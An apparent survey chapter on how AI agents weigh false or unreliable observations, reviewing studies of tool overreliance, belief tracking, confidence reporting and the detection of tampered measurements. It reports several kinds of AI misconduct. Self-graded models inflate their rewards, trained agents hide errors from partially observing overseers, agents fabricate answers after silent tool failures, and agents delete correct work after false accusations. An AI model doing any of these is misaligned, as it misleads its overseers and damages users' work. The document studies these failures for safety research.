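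The operator also has to know what the agent really believes, but if the operator asks for a probability and rewards the agent according to the answer, the answer becomes another reading that the agent controls. Africa and Ting tested a similar arrangement by training two small language models that did a task and then graded their own work from 0 to 1. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. With outside grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20.

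Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades on summaries exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they determined it. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the reward doesn't depend on them, to influence later decisions about the models' use.

An objection to belief-based rewards is that the agent has to learn its model, possibly from data it has already tampered with. If the sensor was covered throughout training, the agent may learn that pumps hardly ever fail. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail badly in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Many errors do cause such failures, but the error in the table's last row increases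 the agent's reward, so its rewards would not prompt it to correct the error.

According to the incentive analysis in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), if an observation affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. Such an agent has no motive to corrupt its own data, though it may still do so by accident. To catch these accidents, the training data need to include some inspections that the agent cannot influence, because sensor readings alone may not show whether a pump is working or its sensor is covered.

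### Overseers who see only part of what happens

A person's rating of an agent is also a kind of reading, and the agent's actions affect what the person sees.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an agent's runs, and the system infers from their choices what to reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes the case where people see only part of each run but the system assumes they saw all of it. Each person forms a belief about what happened and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief, so training favors the policy that looks best to them.

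They prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but is not must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that does not look best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better, and people overestimate its runs by more on average.
- Overjustification: people underestimate its runs by less, but the policy achieves less.

A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

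In examples from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and the overseer sees only a log. If the overseer trusts an error-free log too much, the agent learns to hide errors. If the overseer is too suspicious of one, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants. They call this second behavior overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

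Training can instead model what the overseer sees and believes. In four small tests, standard training never found the best policy. Training with this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. When two outcomes look identical to the overseer, comparisons provide information only about their average value, so even unlimited feedback may not show which one the overseer wants.

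These failures come from training on a mistaken measure of what people want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person would ever interfere with what the person sees. It counts an action as interference if another action has the same effects but gives the person strictly more information. It finds three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

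The assistant may change what a person sees because it has no other way to communicate something it knows. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. The best it can do is hide the incompatible ones. The assistant may also show the person a choice that is not really available in order to learn their preferences. The first reason disappears if the assistant can communicate freely or has no private information, and the second disappears if the person can freely tell the assistant what they want.

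The third reason is human error. Suppose a person chooses between two options with probabilities proportional to exp(expected value). One option is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better. With the manual, the person often errs when the difference is only 1, and earns 3.86 on average. With the summary, the person always expects the better option to be worth 4, and earns 3.93 on average.

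Emmons and colleagues also prove that the person's beliefs can stay calibrated despite the interference if the person knows the assistant's policy. The shortened software list is then more informative than the full one, because it shows which versions are compatible. The same condition applied to the covered sensor, where the filter's model had to include the cover. In practice, few people know a trained system's policy that precisely.

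### Detecting tampered measurements

An overseer with several measurements can look for signs that someone has tampered with them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four early test sets for this, using language models much smaller than today's. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In a trusted portion of the examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted portion, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome is failure. The detector must give real successes higher scores than fake ones without learning the true outcomes in the untrusted portion.

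| Test set | True outcome | Measurements | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A simulated diamond is still in the vault after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and a printed list of contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Three methods beat the baselines; the best was far from perfect |
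| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three properties of an edited version | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten test cases | No method beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamond results. According to its discussion, the best methods almost match a detector trained on the true outcomes, but according to its results section, none comes close.

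The detectors start from a model trained to predict the measurements. That model scored a random positive measurement above a random negative one 97% of the time on the diamond test set and 77% of the time on the program test set, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the detectors' failure on programs may therefore come from a weak starting model.

One of the more successful methods learns to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, since a failed tampering attempt may change only some of them. It then looks for similar signs in cases where all the measurements agree. The text and program test sets contained no strong traces of failed attempts, which may be another reason the results there were weaker. The examples were also fixed in advance, so no agent had learned to avoid the detectors. An agent rewarded for passing a detector has the same incentive to mislead it as the pump's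 agent has to cover its sensor.

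## How language-model agents respond to false tool results

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each action. The model may call a tool, such as a web search, and the program adds the tool's output to the text given to the model at the next step. In POMDP terms, the tool's output is the observation and the accumulated text is the history. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe agents this way and point out that the usual design keeps no explicit belief, so the model has to infer the state from the history each time it acts.

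Such an agent usually has no explicit observation model either. The pump's agent has a figure for how often its sensor gives a false "warning" (one step in ten), but a language model has no such figure for how often a search engine returns a false date. Its training and prompt determine how much weight it gives to a tool's output. Researchers can measure that weight by making the output false and observing what the agent does.

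### When a tool returns a wrong answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, fed false results from three tools to 14 models.

- Web search: agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- Sub-agent: a second language model supplied five-sentence summaries of papers and novels, with one headline claim replaced by a false one.
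- Code executor: agents ran programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The tool multiplied every printed number by a fixed factor between one half and two, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases with a false tool result in which the false content reaches the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

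| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a tool's answer can be reasonable even when the model would have been right alone. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right and assigns a 99% probability to a code executor being right. When they disagree, the odds in favor of the executor are 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.9, or 11 to 1, so the model should defer. If the executor were right only 80% of the time, the odds would be 4 to 9 and the model should keep its own answer. The agents had no warning that the tools were faulty, so some of the cases where they adopted a tool's wrong answer may reflect reasonable trust.

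When the false search results contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time, which no sensible estimate of a search engine's reliability would justify.

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, from runs in which two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false result from the code executor and gave it to the user. The first model had mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and written down the correct value in 73%. The second had done so in 96% and 64%, respectively. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user.

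Agents often made extra tool calls after a false result, especially with the code executor. Running the same program again could not help, because the factor distorting the output stayed the same throughout a problem. The second result was no more independent than a sensor's repeat of its first reading. A program that printed the number 1 would have exposed the fault and revealed the factor.

Models differed widely with the code executor, where the adoption rate was 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B and 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. In a smaller web search test of 90 questions, Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four models had adoption rates between 49% and 59% and override rates between 33% and 40%. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

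Errors also compounded when a task needed two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of these tasks right with true results, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned false ones.

### Which remedies helped

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on six models. The table shows the adoption rates for plausible errors.

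| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The first instruction reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject true results. With correct search results, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Asking for more checks left accuracy almost unchanged.

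Reliability labels on search results had a small effect. The adoption rate was 70.3% for results labeled "Low" and 74.9% for the same kind of results labeled "High". An agent that used the label to estimate the tool's error rate should have shown a much larger difference, unless it judged the label to be weak evidence.

Further training did not help much. Teaching models to prefer resisting false results reduced adoption of those results by at most 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy with true results fell by 1.7 points. Yet in three models, a simple classifier could distinguish true code results from false ones almost perfectly using the model's internal activity. Adding the corresponding signal to that activity made the models adopt false results less often, but clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three.

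### Faults that announce themselves

Agents notice a fault much more often when it produces an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the second figure overstates their ability to spot false values. An instruction to check each result made no difference in the only pair of models tested with it, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

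Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with four models. When a tool silently cut off part of its data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported the sum as the total revenue. When the tool denied access, only 15.3% of runs ended with such an answer, and in 78.1% the agent admitted that it had no result or gave none. A cut-off table looks like a normal one, just as a "normal" reading from a stuck sensor looks like a real one.

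A second program that checked answers against the tool outputs reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%. This check works when the agent has invented a number, but is less helpful when the tool itself returned a wrong one.

Some agents don't check the warning signs they have. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models a trained classifier for sorting research papers by subject, along with a score that flags papers the classifier is likely to get wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the classifier at least 97.6% of the time, and in 83% of cases it made one tool call and never checked the score.

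### False results against no results

Comparing true and false tool results shows how much corruption hurts, but not whether the agent would be better off without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added a third condition, in which the tool returned no evidence. The agent's prompt, tools and eight-step limit were the same in all three conditions, and only the tool's response changed. Asking the model without any tools would have been a worse baseline, because the prompt and the number of steps would have changed too.

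HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER contains claims to check. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages correct. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the share of runs with false results at which having the tool stops being worthwhile, assuming the results in each run are either all true or all false.

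| Model and task | True results | No results | False results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

A model that can answer more questions without a tool gains less from a working tool and can lose more from a broken one. Llama-3.1-8B can answer so few HotpotQA questions on its own that even a very unreliable search helps. GPT-4o is better off without the search if the results mislead it in more than about one run in five.

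An agent with a correct observation model does no worse, on average, when it receives more information. All five scores are far lower with false results than with no results, so these agents were not discounting the results as they should have. But some of the loss has causes other than believing false evidence. In the main HotpotQA test, the false results were paragraphs from the wrong pages, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps. It seems to have kept searching for something useful until it ran out of steps.

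Two further tests on Qwen2.5-7B compared brief and lasting corruption. When every search returned a related but wrong page, the score was 9.5, still well below the 22.3 for no evidence. When only the first search was misleading and the rest were accurate, the score recovered to 39.1. One false reading did limited harm as long as true ones followed, as with the pump's filter, where a "normal" reading cancels a "warning".

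Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the agent reject bad evidence. A warning in the prompt helped slightly. A stricter check accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, this check caught nearly all the false results, but the gain was limited because the agent then had to answer from its own knowledge. Even a perfect filter could only raise its score from 4.7 to about 22.3. Llama-3.1-8B would score at most 2.9 with a perfect filter, and the check made that model perform worse. Rejecting bad evidence helps little unless the agent has a good answer of its own or another source to consult.

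### True evidence that agents ignore

The opposite mistake is to give a true observation too little weight. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed records of 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 68 of them (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

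In 34 runs the agents noticed signs of trouble and responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble.

A language model, Claude, did all the annotation behind these figures, and no person has checked its judgments about the evidence. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which agents used contradicting evidence and then succeeded, however common they are. Most of the errors began with a bad decision or an invented fact, so the study is mainly about agents that fail to correct themselves, not about false tool results.

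Wang, Leong and colleagues looked at what happens inside the model at such moments. They collected 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent ignored what it had just seen. In their opening example, the agent sees a knife on the table and then sets off to look for a knife. They appended a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact to the history and compared the model's scores for the two answers:

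β = [score("yes") − score("no")] with the history − the same difference without it

The difference between the scores is the log odds that the model will answer "yes" instead of "no", so β measures how far the history has moved those odds.

The model's measured belief was close to neutral before it acted. After the action but before the result, the belief became strongly wrong because the model predicted a particular outcome. The true observation then moved the belief in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer. This effect is called belief inertia. A Kalman filter behaves the same way when its prediction variance is far too small.

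When the researchers added a correct description of the state to the history, the measured belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often. This suggests that the stale belief caused many of the failures, though the description may also have helped by making the task easier. The researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the measurements do not show how common the problem is. The trained agents were small Qwen models with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters.

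### False accusations

A message from a person is also an observation that may be false. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. In one of the 365 tasks, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault. The files contain the approval, but only the certificate provider's system could show whether the accusation is true. The agent should leave the certificate in place and ask for information from that system. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate, even after finding that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections.

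Fourteen models ran in Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. The share of runs in which a model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. In more than half of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work, it first cited the evidence supporting that work.

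An accusation is some evidence of a fault, since people complain more often about work that is broken. But it would rarely justify enough confidence for an irreversible change when the agent can easily ask a question first. Deleting a certificate on an unsupported claim is like overhauling the pump after one "warning" instead of inspecting it, so the mistake may lie in the choice of action as much as in the belief.

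Mao and colleagues tested several safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without safeguards, the models damaged work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule that required checkable evidence before an agent reversed finished work cut this to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible commands when the recent record showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence cut it to 10.8%. But all the accusations in the test were false, so an agent that never changed anything would have had a perfect score. The test did not measure how often the safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

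### How far the comparison with a filter goes

In filtering terms, an agent that adopts a false search result gives a reading too much weight, and one that overlooks the knife gives a true one too little. Raising or lowering the agent's trust in all observations would therefore reduce one error and worsen the other. The agent needs to weight readings according to their source, which a filter does by treating reliability as part of the hidden state.

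A few experiments directly measure how models weigh evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tells models a rate and how reliable its source is, then compares their responses with a Bayesian reference. Qwen3-32B gave a less reliable source's claim less weight from the start and also abandoned it faster as new observations arrived. Qwen3-8B only abandoned it faster. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the fact that a rational agent cannot predict which way its belief will change next, because it would already have made that change. The tested models failed this check by overreacting to new data.

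In other cases the comparison is only an analogy, because the behavior may not come from a belief. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command they have just seen fail. Language models tend to copy text they have recently read, which here includes the failed command. This tendency outweighed the effect of the error message by a median of 7 to 1. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models in simple grid worlds often represented the state more accurately than their actions reflected. The Qwen models that wrote down the right sum and reported the wrong one may have had the same problem. Improving how models update their beliefs would not fix either the copying or the gap between belief and action.

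How much weight a model gives a reading can also depend on where the text says it came from. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted false arithmetic results 1.8% of the time when the results were presented as information from the user, and 40.2% of the time when the same results came from the tool. The comparison is not exact, because the models could not run code when the user supplied the results. In web search, the source made almost no difference.

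Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of December 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July, are among the strongest tested, but they appear only in the accusation experiment. None of the experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The results do not settle whether stronger models will do better. Larger models generally adopted fewer false results in Yang and colleagues' tests, but among the small models that Wang and Vemuri tested, the larger ones deferred more. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families.

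## Beliefs and stated confidence in language-model agents

A typical language-model agent has no module that stores a belief, but its network may still compute one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Its hidden state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step.

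Because the researchers had chosen the hidden process, they could run the exact Bayes filter on every sequence. They then used linear regression to estimate the filter's belief from the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each position:

b̂ = W a + c

Here a is the list of activations at one position and b̂ is the estimated belief. The regression fits W and c once for all sequences. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that the exact filter can reach form a fractal. The pattern in the estimates grew sharper during training and closely matched this fractal. In another process, some beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The regression could distinguish these beliefs too, but only by using activations from several layers of the network at once.

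A filter takes readings one at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that the network adds up separate contributions from earlier symbols, which approximates the exact update. In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues trained networks on processes made of several parts. When the parts were independent, the networks kept a separate belief about each one. For a machine with twenty parts, that takes twenty numbers instead of a million. Early in training, the networks tended to keep separate beliefs even when the parts depended on each other, which made them somewhat less accurate. Separate beliefs about the pump and its sensor would leave out the fact that a failure is much more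 likely if the sensor is stuck.

These experiments do not show that a deployed agent tracks its environment well. The test sequences came from the same process as the training data, so the network had learned the right model. A deployed agent may encounter tools and faults that its training data did not cover, so its model may be wrong. The networks also took no actions. Even if a regression can recover a belief from the activations, the network may not use that belief to choose what to do. Okcu and colleagues found such a gap between belief and action in their grid worlds.

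### Confident captures in a chess game

Operators who can't read activations can ask the agent for a probability and let it act alone when the number is high. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested such probabilities in a chess variant where each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. The first transfer is allowed on the fourth turn, and another is allowed 15 moves after each transfer. A player wins by capturing the enemy's royal piece. The model played against a simple program with fixed rules. On every turn, it chose a move and listed the squares most likely to hold the enemy's royal piece, with a probability for each. The game program recorded the piece's actual location.

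The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It made 62 captures after assigning a probability of at least 0.5 that the captured piece was the royal one, and it was right once. Its Brier score at captures was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for giving every enemy piece the same probability.

The confident errors account for about 99% of that difference. Joshi argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, so this concentration suggests a failure specific to acting on hidden information. But the Brier score produces this pattern for any overconfident forecaster. A wrong forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.81, while a wrong forecast of one in twelve receives 0.007. A separate benchmark had also ranked this model the worst calibrated of 15.

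Captures are not a random sample of the model's beliefs, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, and a correct capture ends the game while a wrong one does not. A second comparison avoids this by scoring every listed square on every turn once transfers were possible. The model still did worse than the uniform guess, by 0.059 in one batch of games and 0.070 in the other.

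The royal piece may have been nearly impossible to find. Against this opponent, even an exact tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat the uniform guess. A calibrated model would therefore have given every piece a low probability.

The stated beliefs may also have had little influence on the moves. In 91 captures the model had listed at least two squares, but only 24 of the captured pieces were on a listed square. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares, then captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be royal, so the model won, and the game would count as a success if only wins and losses were recorded.

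Joshi ran a smaller test on other models, counting only the confident captures.

| Model | Correct confident captures | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output allowed | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 22% to 79% |

The samples are too small to rank most of these models. Raising Gemini 3 Flash's output limit changed its rate by 11 points, close to the 15-point gap between it and GPT-5 mini.

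### Learning to predict one's own success

A forecast of success is easier to check than a belief about a hidden state, because every attempt ends in success or failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at each step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The main tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. During training, the agent made six attempts at each task, and the outcome of an attempt became the label for all its steps. Each step earned

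1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. Hathidara tried four versions, each with a small extra term to spread out the forecasts or keep them away from 0 and 1.

Training reduced the expected calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failing attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

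AUROC, a measure of ranking, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a step from a successful attempt has a higher confidence than a step from a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over the first three steps, it rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But this pooled score compares steps from different tasks, so differences in task difficulty can look like foresight.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds nine times, then makes ten at a hard task and succeeds once. It states 0.9 confidence on every easy attempt and 0.1 on every hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs. The agent ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Within each task the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent's stated confidence does not distinguish successes from failures.

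Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the score for this within-task comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, which was not a reliable improvement. The agent had mainly learned to recognize hard tasks sooner. In TextWorld, another text environment, the within-task score rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts.

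A step's position in the attempt also inflates the pooled score, because late steps come mostly from failing attempts. When Hathidara scored all steps together, a rule that simply lowers confidence at every step matched or beat the trained agents. Over the first three steps, that rule did no better than chance.

The trained signal could still help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. The signal is less useful for detecting corruption. If a false search result spoils one attempt at an easy task, that attempt differs from others at the same task, and the ALFWorld agent did not learn to detect such differences.

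### What one agent tells the next

Uncertainty can disappear when one agent passes its result to another. An agent that reports only "inspect the pump" sends the same message whether its belief in failure is 0.11 or 0.84. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which two agents each choose among three search queries. One assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the other assigns 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both send the first query, so the next agent cannot tell that the second agent's choice was nearly a three-way tie. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because a well-formed query or a fluent answer looks more reliable than the decision behind it.

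A single probability restores some of this information, but it doesn't show which alternatives were close or why. Shi and colleagues propose passing along some of the network's activations instead. They sampled 20 answers per question from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. A predictor given the activations identified uncertain cases better than one given the answer alone, the answer with a score, or the answer with a verbal description of the doubt. They didn't test whether a second agent made better decisions with this information. The method also requires access to the first model's internals and a second model that can use them.

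Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained one agent to report the probability that its answer is correct and a second agent to use that probability. The first agent answers part of a question, then writes an assessment of its answer. The system calculates the probability from the model's scores for two designated tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. Training rewards correct answers and accurate probabilities. The second agent then trains on the first agent's actual reports, with extra weight on the parts of its own output that depend most on the reported probability.

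On questions that need several searches, pairs of Qwen3-8B agents trained this way answered 59.0% correctly. Pairs trained without confidence reports answered 47.5% correctly, less than the 50.5% for a single trained agent. Fan and colleagues then hid the first agent's probability from the trained second agent or replaced it with a random number.

| Task | True confidence | Hidden | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
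| Search, one report passed on | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Search, two reports combined | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Reviewing a logic answer | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Reviewing a math answer | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

The second agent had trained with a number in every report, so the unfamiliar input may explain some of the loss in the "Hidden" column. In the review tasks, it could judge the answer from its content when the number was missing, but a false number misled it. In the task with two reports, training without the direct calibration penalty reduced accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a team that passed no confidence.

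The calibration used questions with ordinary search results. If someone falsified the first agent's search results, the agent could be overconfident for the same reason that a correction fitted on working sensors fails on stuck ones. The second agent would then receive a false answer with a high probability attached.

### A Bayes filter outside the model

Other designs give the agent an explicit belief. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) runs the Bayes filter in a separate program. At each step, the language model receives the filter's current belief and a fixed task description, but no past readings. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore produce the same prompt.

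They tested this with GPT-4o on Tiger, a standard POMDP with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the other, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door more likely to be safe yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. After two matching readings, the probability that this door is safe rises to 0.97, and opening it yields 6.7 points on average.

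A version given only the latest reading opened a door immediately in all 40 games and was right in 32. A version that kept its belief as free text did the same. The version given the filter's belief listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and was right in 38 games. Its average discounted return was 3.1, compared with −12.0 for the other two versions.

The evidence for the design is thin. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same setup for 25 games, the model was right in only 21, or 84%. The free-text version was also a weak baseline. Its recorded belief stayed at 50–50, the same value the test assigns when it can't extract a number from the text. On a larger task, an attack on a simulated network with 64 hidden states, the three versions' returns were statistically indistinguishable.

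The filter needs a known transition function and observation model, and its guarantees fail if either is wrong. Suppose listening is only 60% accurate but the filter is set to 85%. After two matching readings, the filter computes a probability of 0.97 when the correct value is 0.69. Opening the door then loses 24 on average.

Hiding the history can make such errors harder to detect. If the pump's sensor were stuck, a language model given only the ordinary filter's belief could not detect that the readings never varied. The engine flags a reading for human review only if its own model gives that reading zero probability. Showing the language model the probability of each reading, which the filter already calculates, would expose some cases where the probability is low but not zero.

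### Beliefs in words and in memory

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to summarize the history as short claims about the environment, each with a verbal label of its certainty. A second model uses these claims, instead of the full history, to choose actions. This keeps the input short, and the method doesn't need a known model of the environment, so it works where nobody can write down a table of probabilities. But Joshi points out that the training rewards success at the task and never checks the belief against the action it led to. The labels can therefore help the second model without being calibrated.

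BeliefMem, from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, keeps uncertainty in the agent's long-term memory. Suppose a service times out several times. An ordinary memory might store "the service has failed", and an agent that avoids the service from then on never discovers that it has recovered. BeliefMem also stores other explanations, such as a temporary limit on requests, each with a score. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation with score p, the score becomes

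p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. In ALFWorld, agents with this memory completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory. When the memory kept only the most probable conclusion, the rate fell to 28.7%.

Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The update rule also has two weaknesses when observations may be false. First, it treats repeated evidence as independent, so if one outage causes three timeouts, each with a strength of 0.7, the score for "failed" rises to 0.97. Second, it reacts too strongly to contradictions. A single observation that supports a competing conclusion cuts the earlier conclusion's score to 0.25, however much evidence supported it. By comparison, one contrary reading from the pump's sensor lowers a belief of 0.99 only to 0.92.

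Despite these weaknesses, BeliefMem outperformed a memory that stored single conclusions in a test with planted errors. The researchers put 102 false conclusions into the memory, choosing cases where the true conclusion did not appear among the top search results. They then made ten updates, drawing on five true and five false observations. BeliefMem ranked the true conclusion above the planted one nearly twice as often as the other memory did. Its strong reaction to contradictions may help, because one true observation can demote a planted error. The same reaction could also let one false observation demote a true memory, but the test did not measure this.

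### Confidence readings fed back to the agent

Another approach adds scores for the agent's answers without changing its history. In *CALVERT*, Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin (2026) show the agent two kinds of score as it works. The confidence score combines the model's own probability that its answer is right with the agreement among repeated answers. The grounding score comes from a second model, which checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The agent then decides whether to answer, search again, rewrite the answer or split the question.

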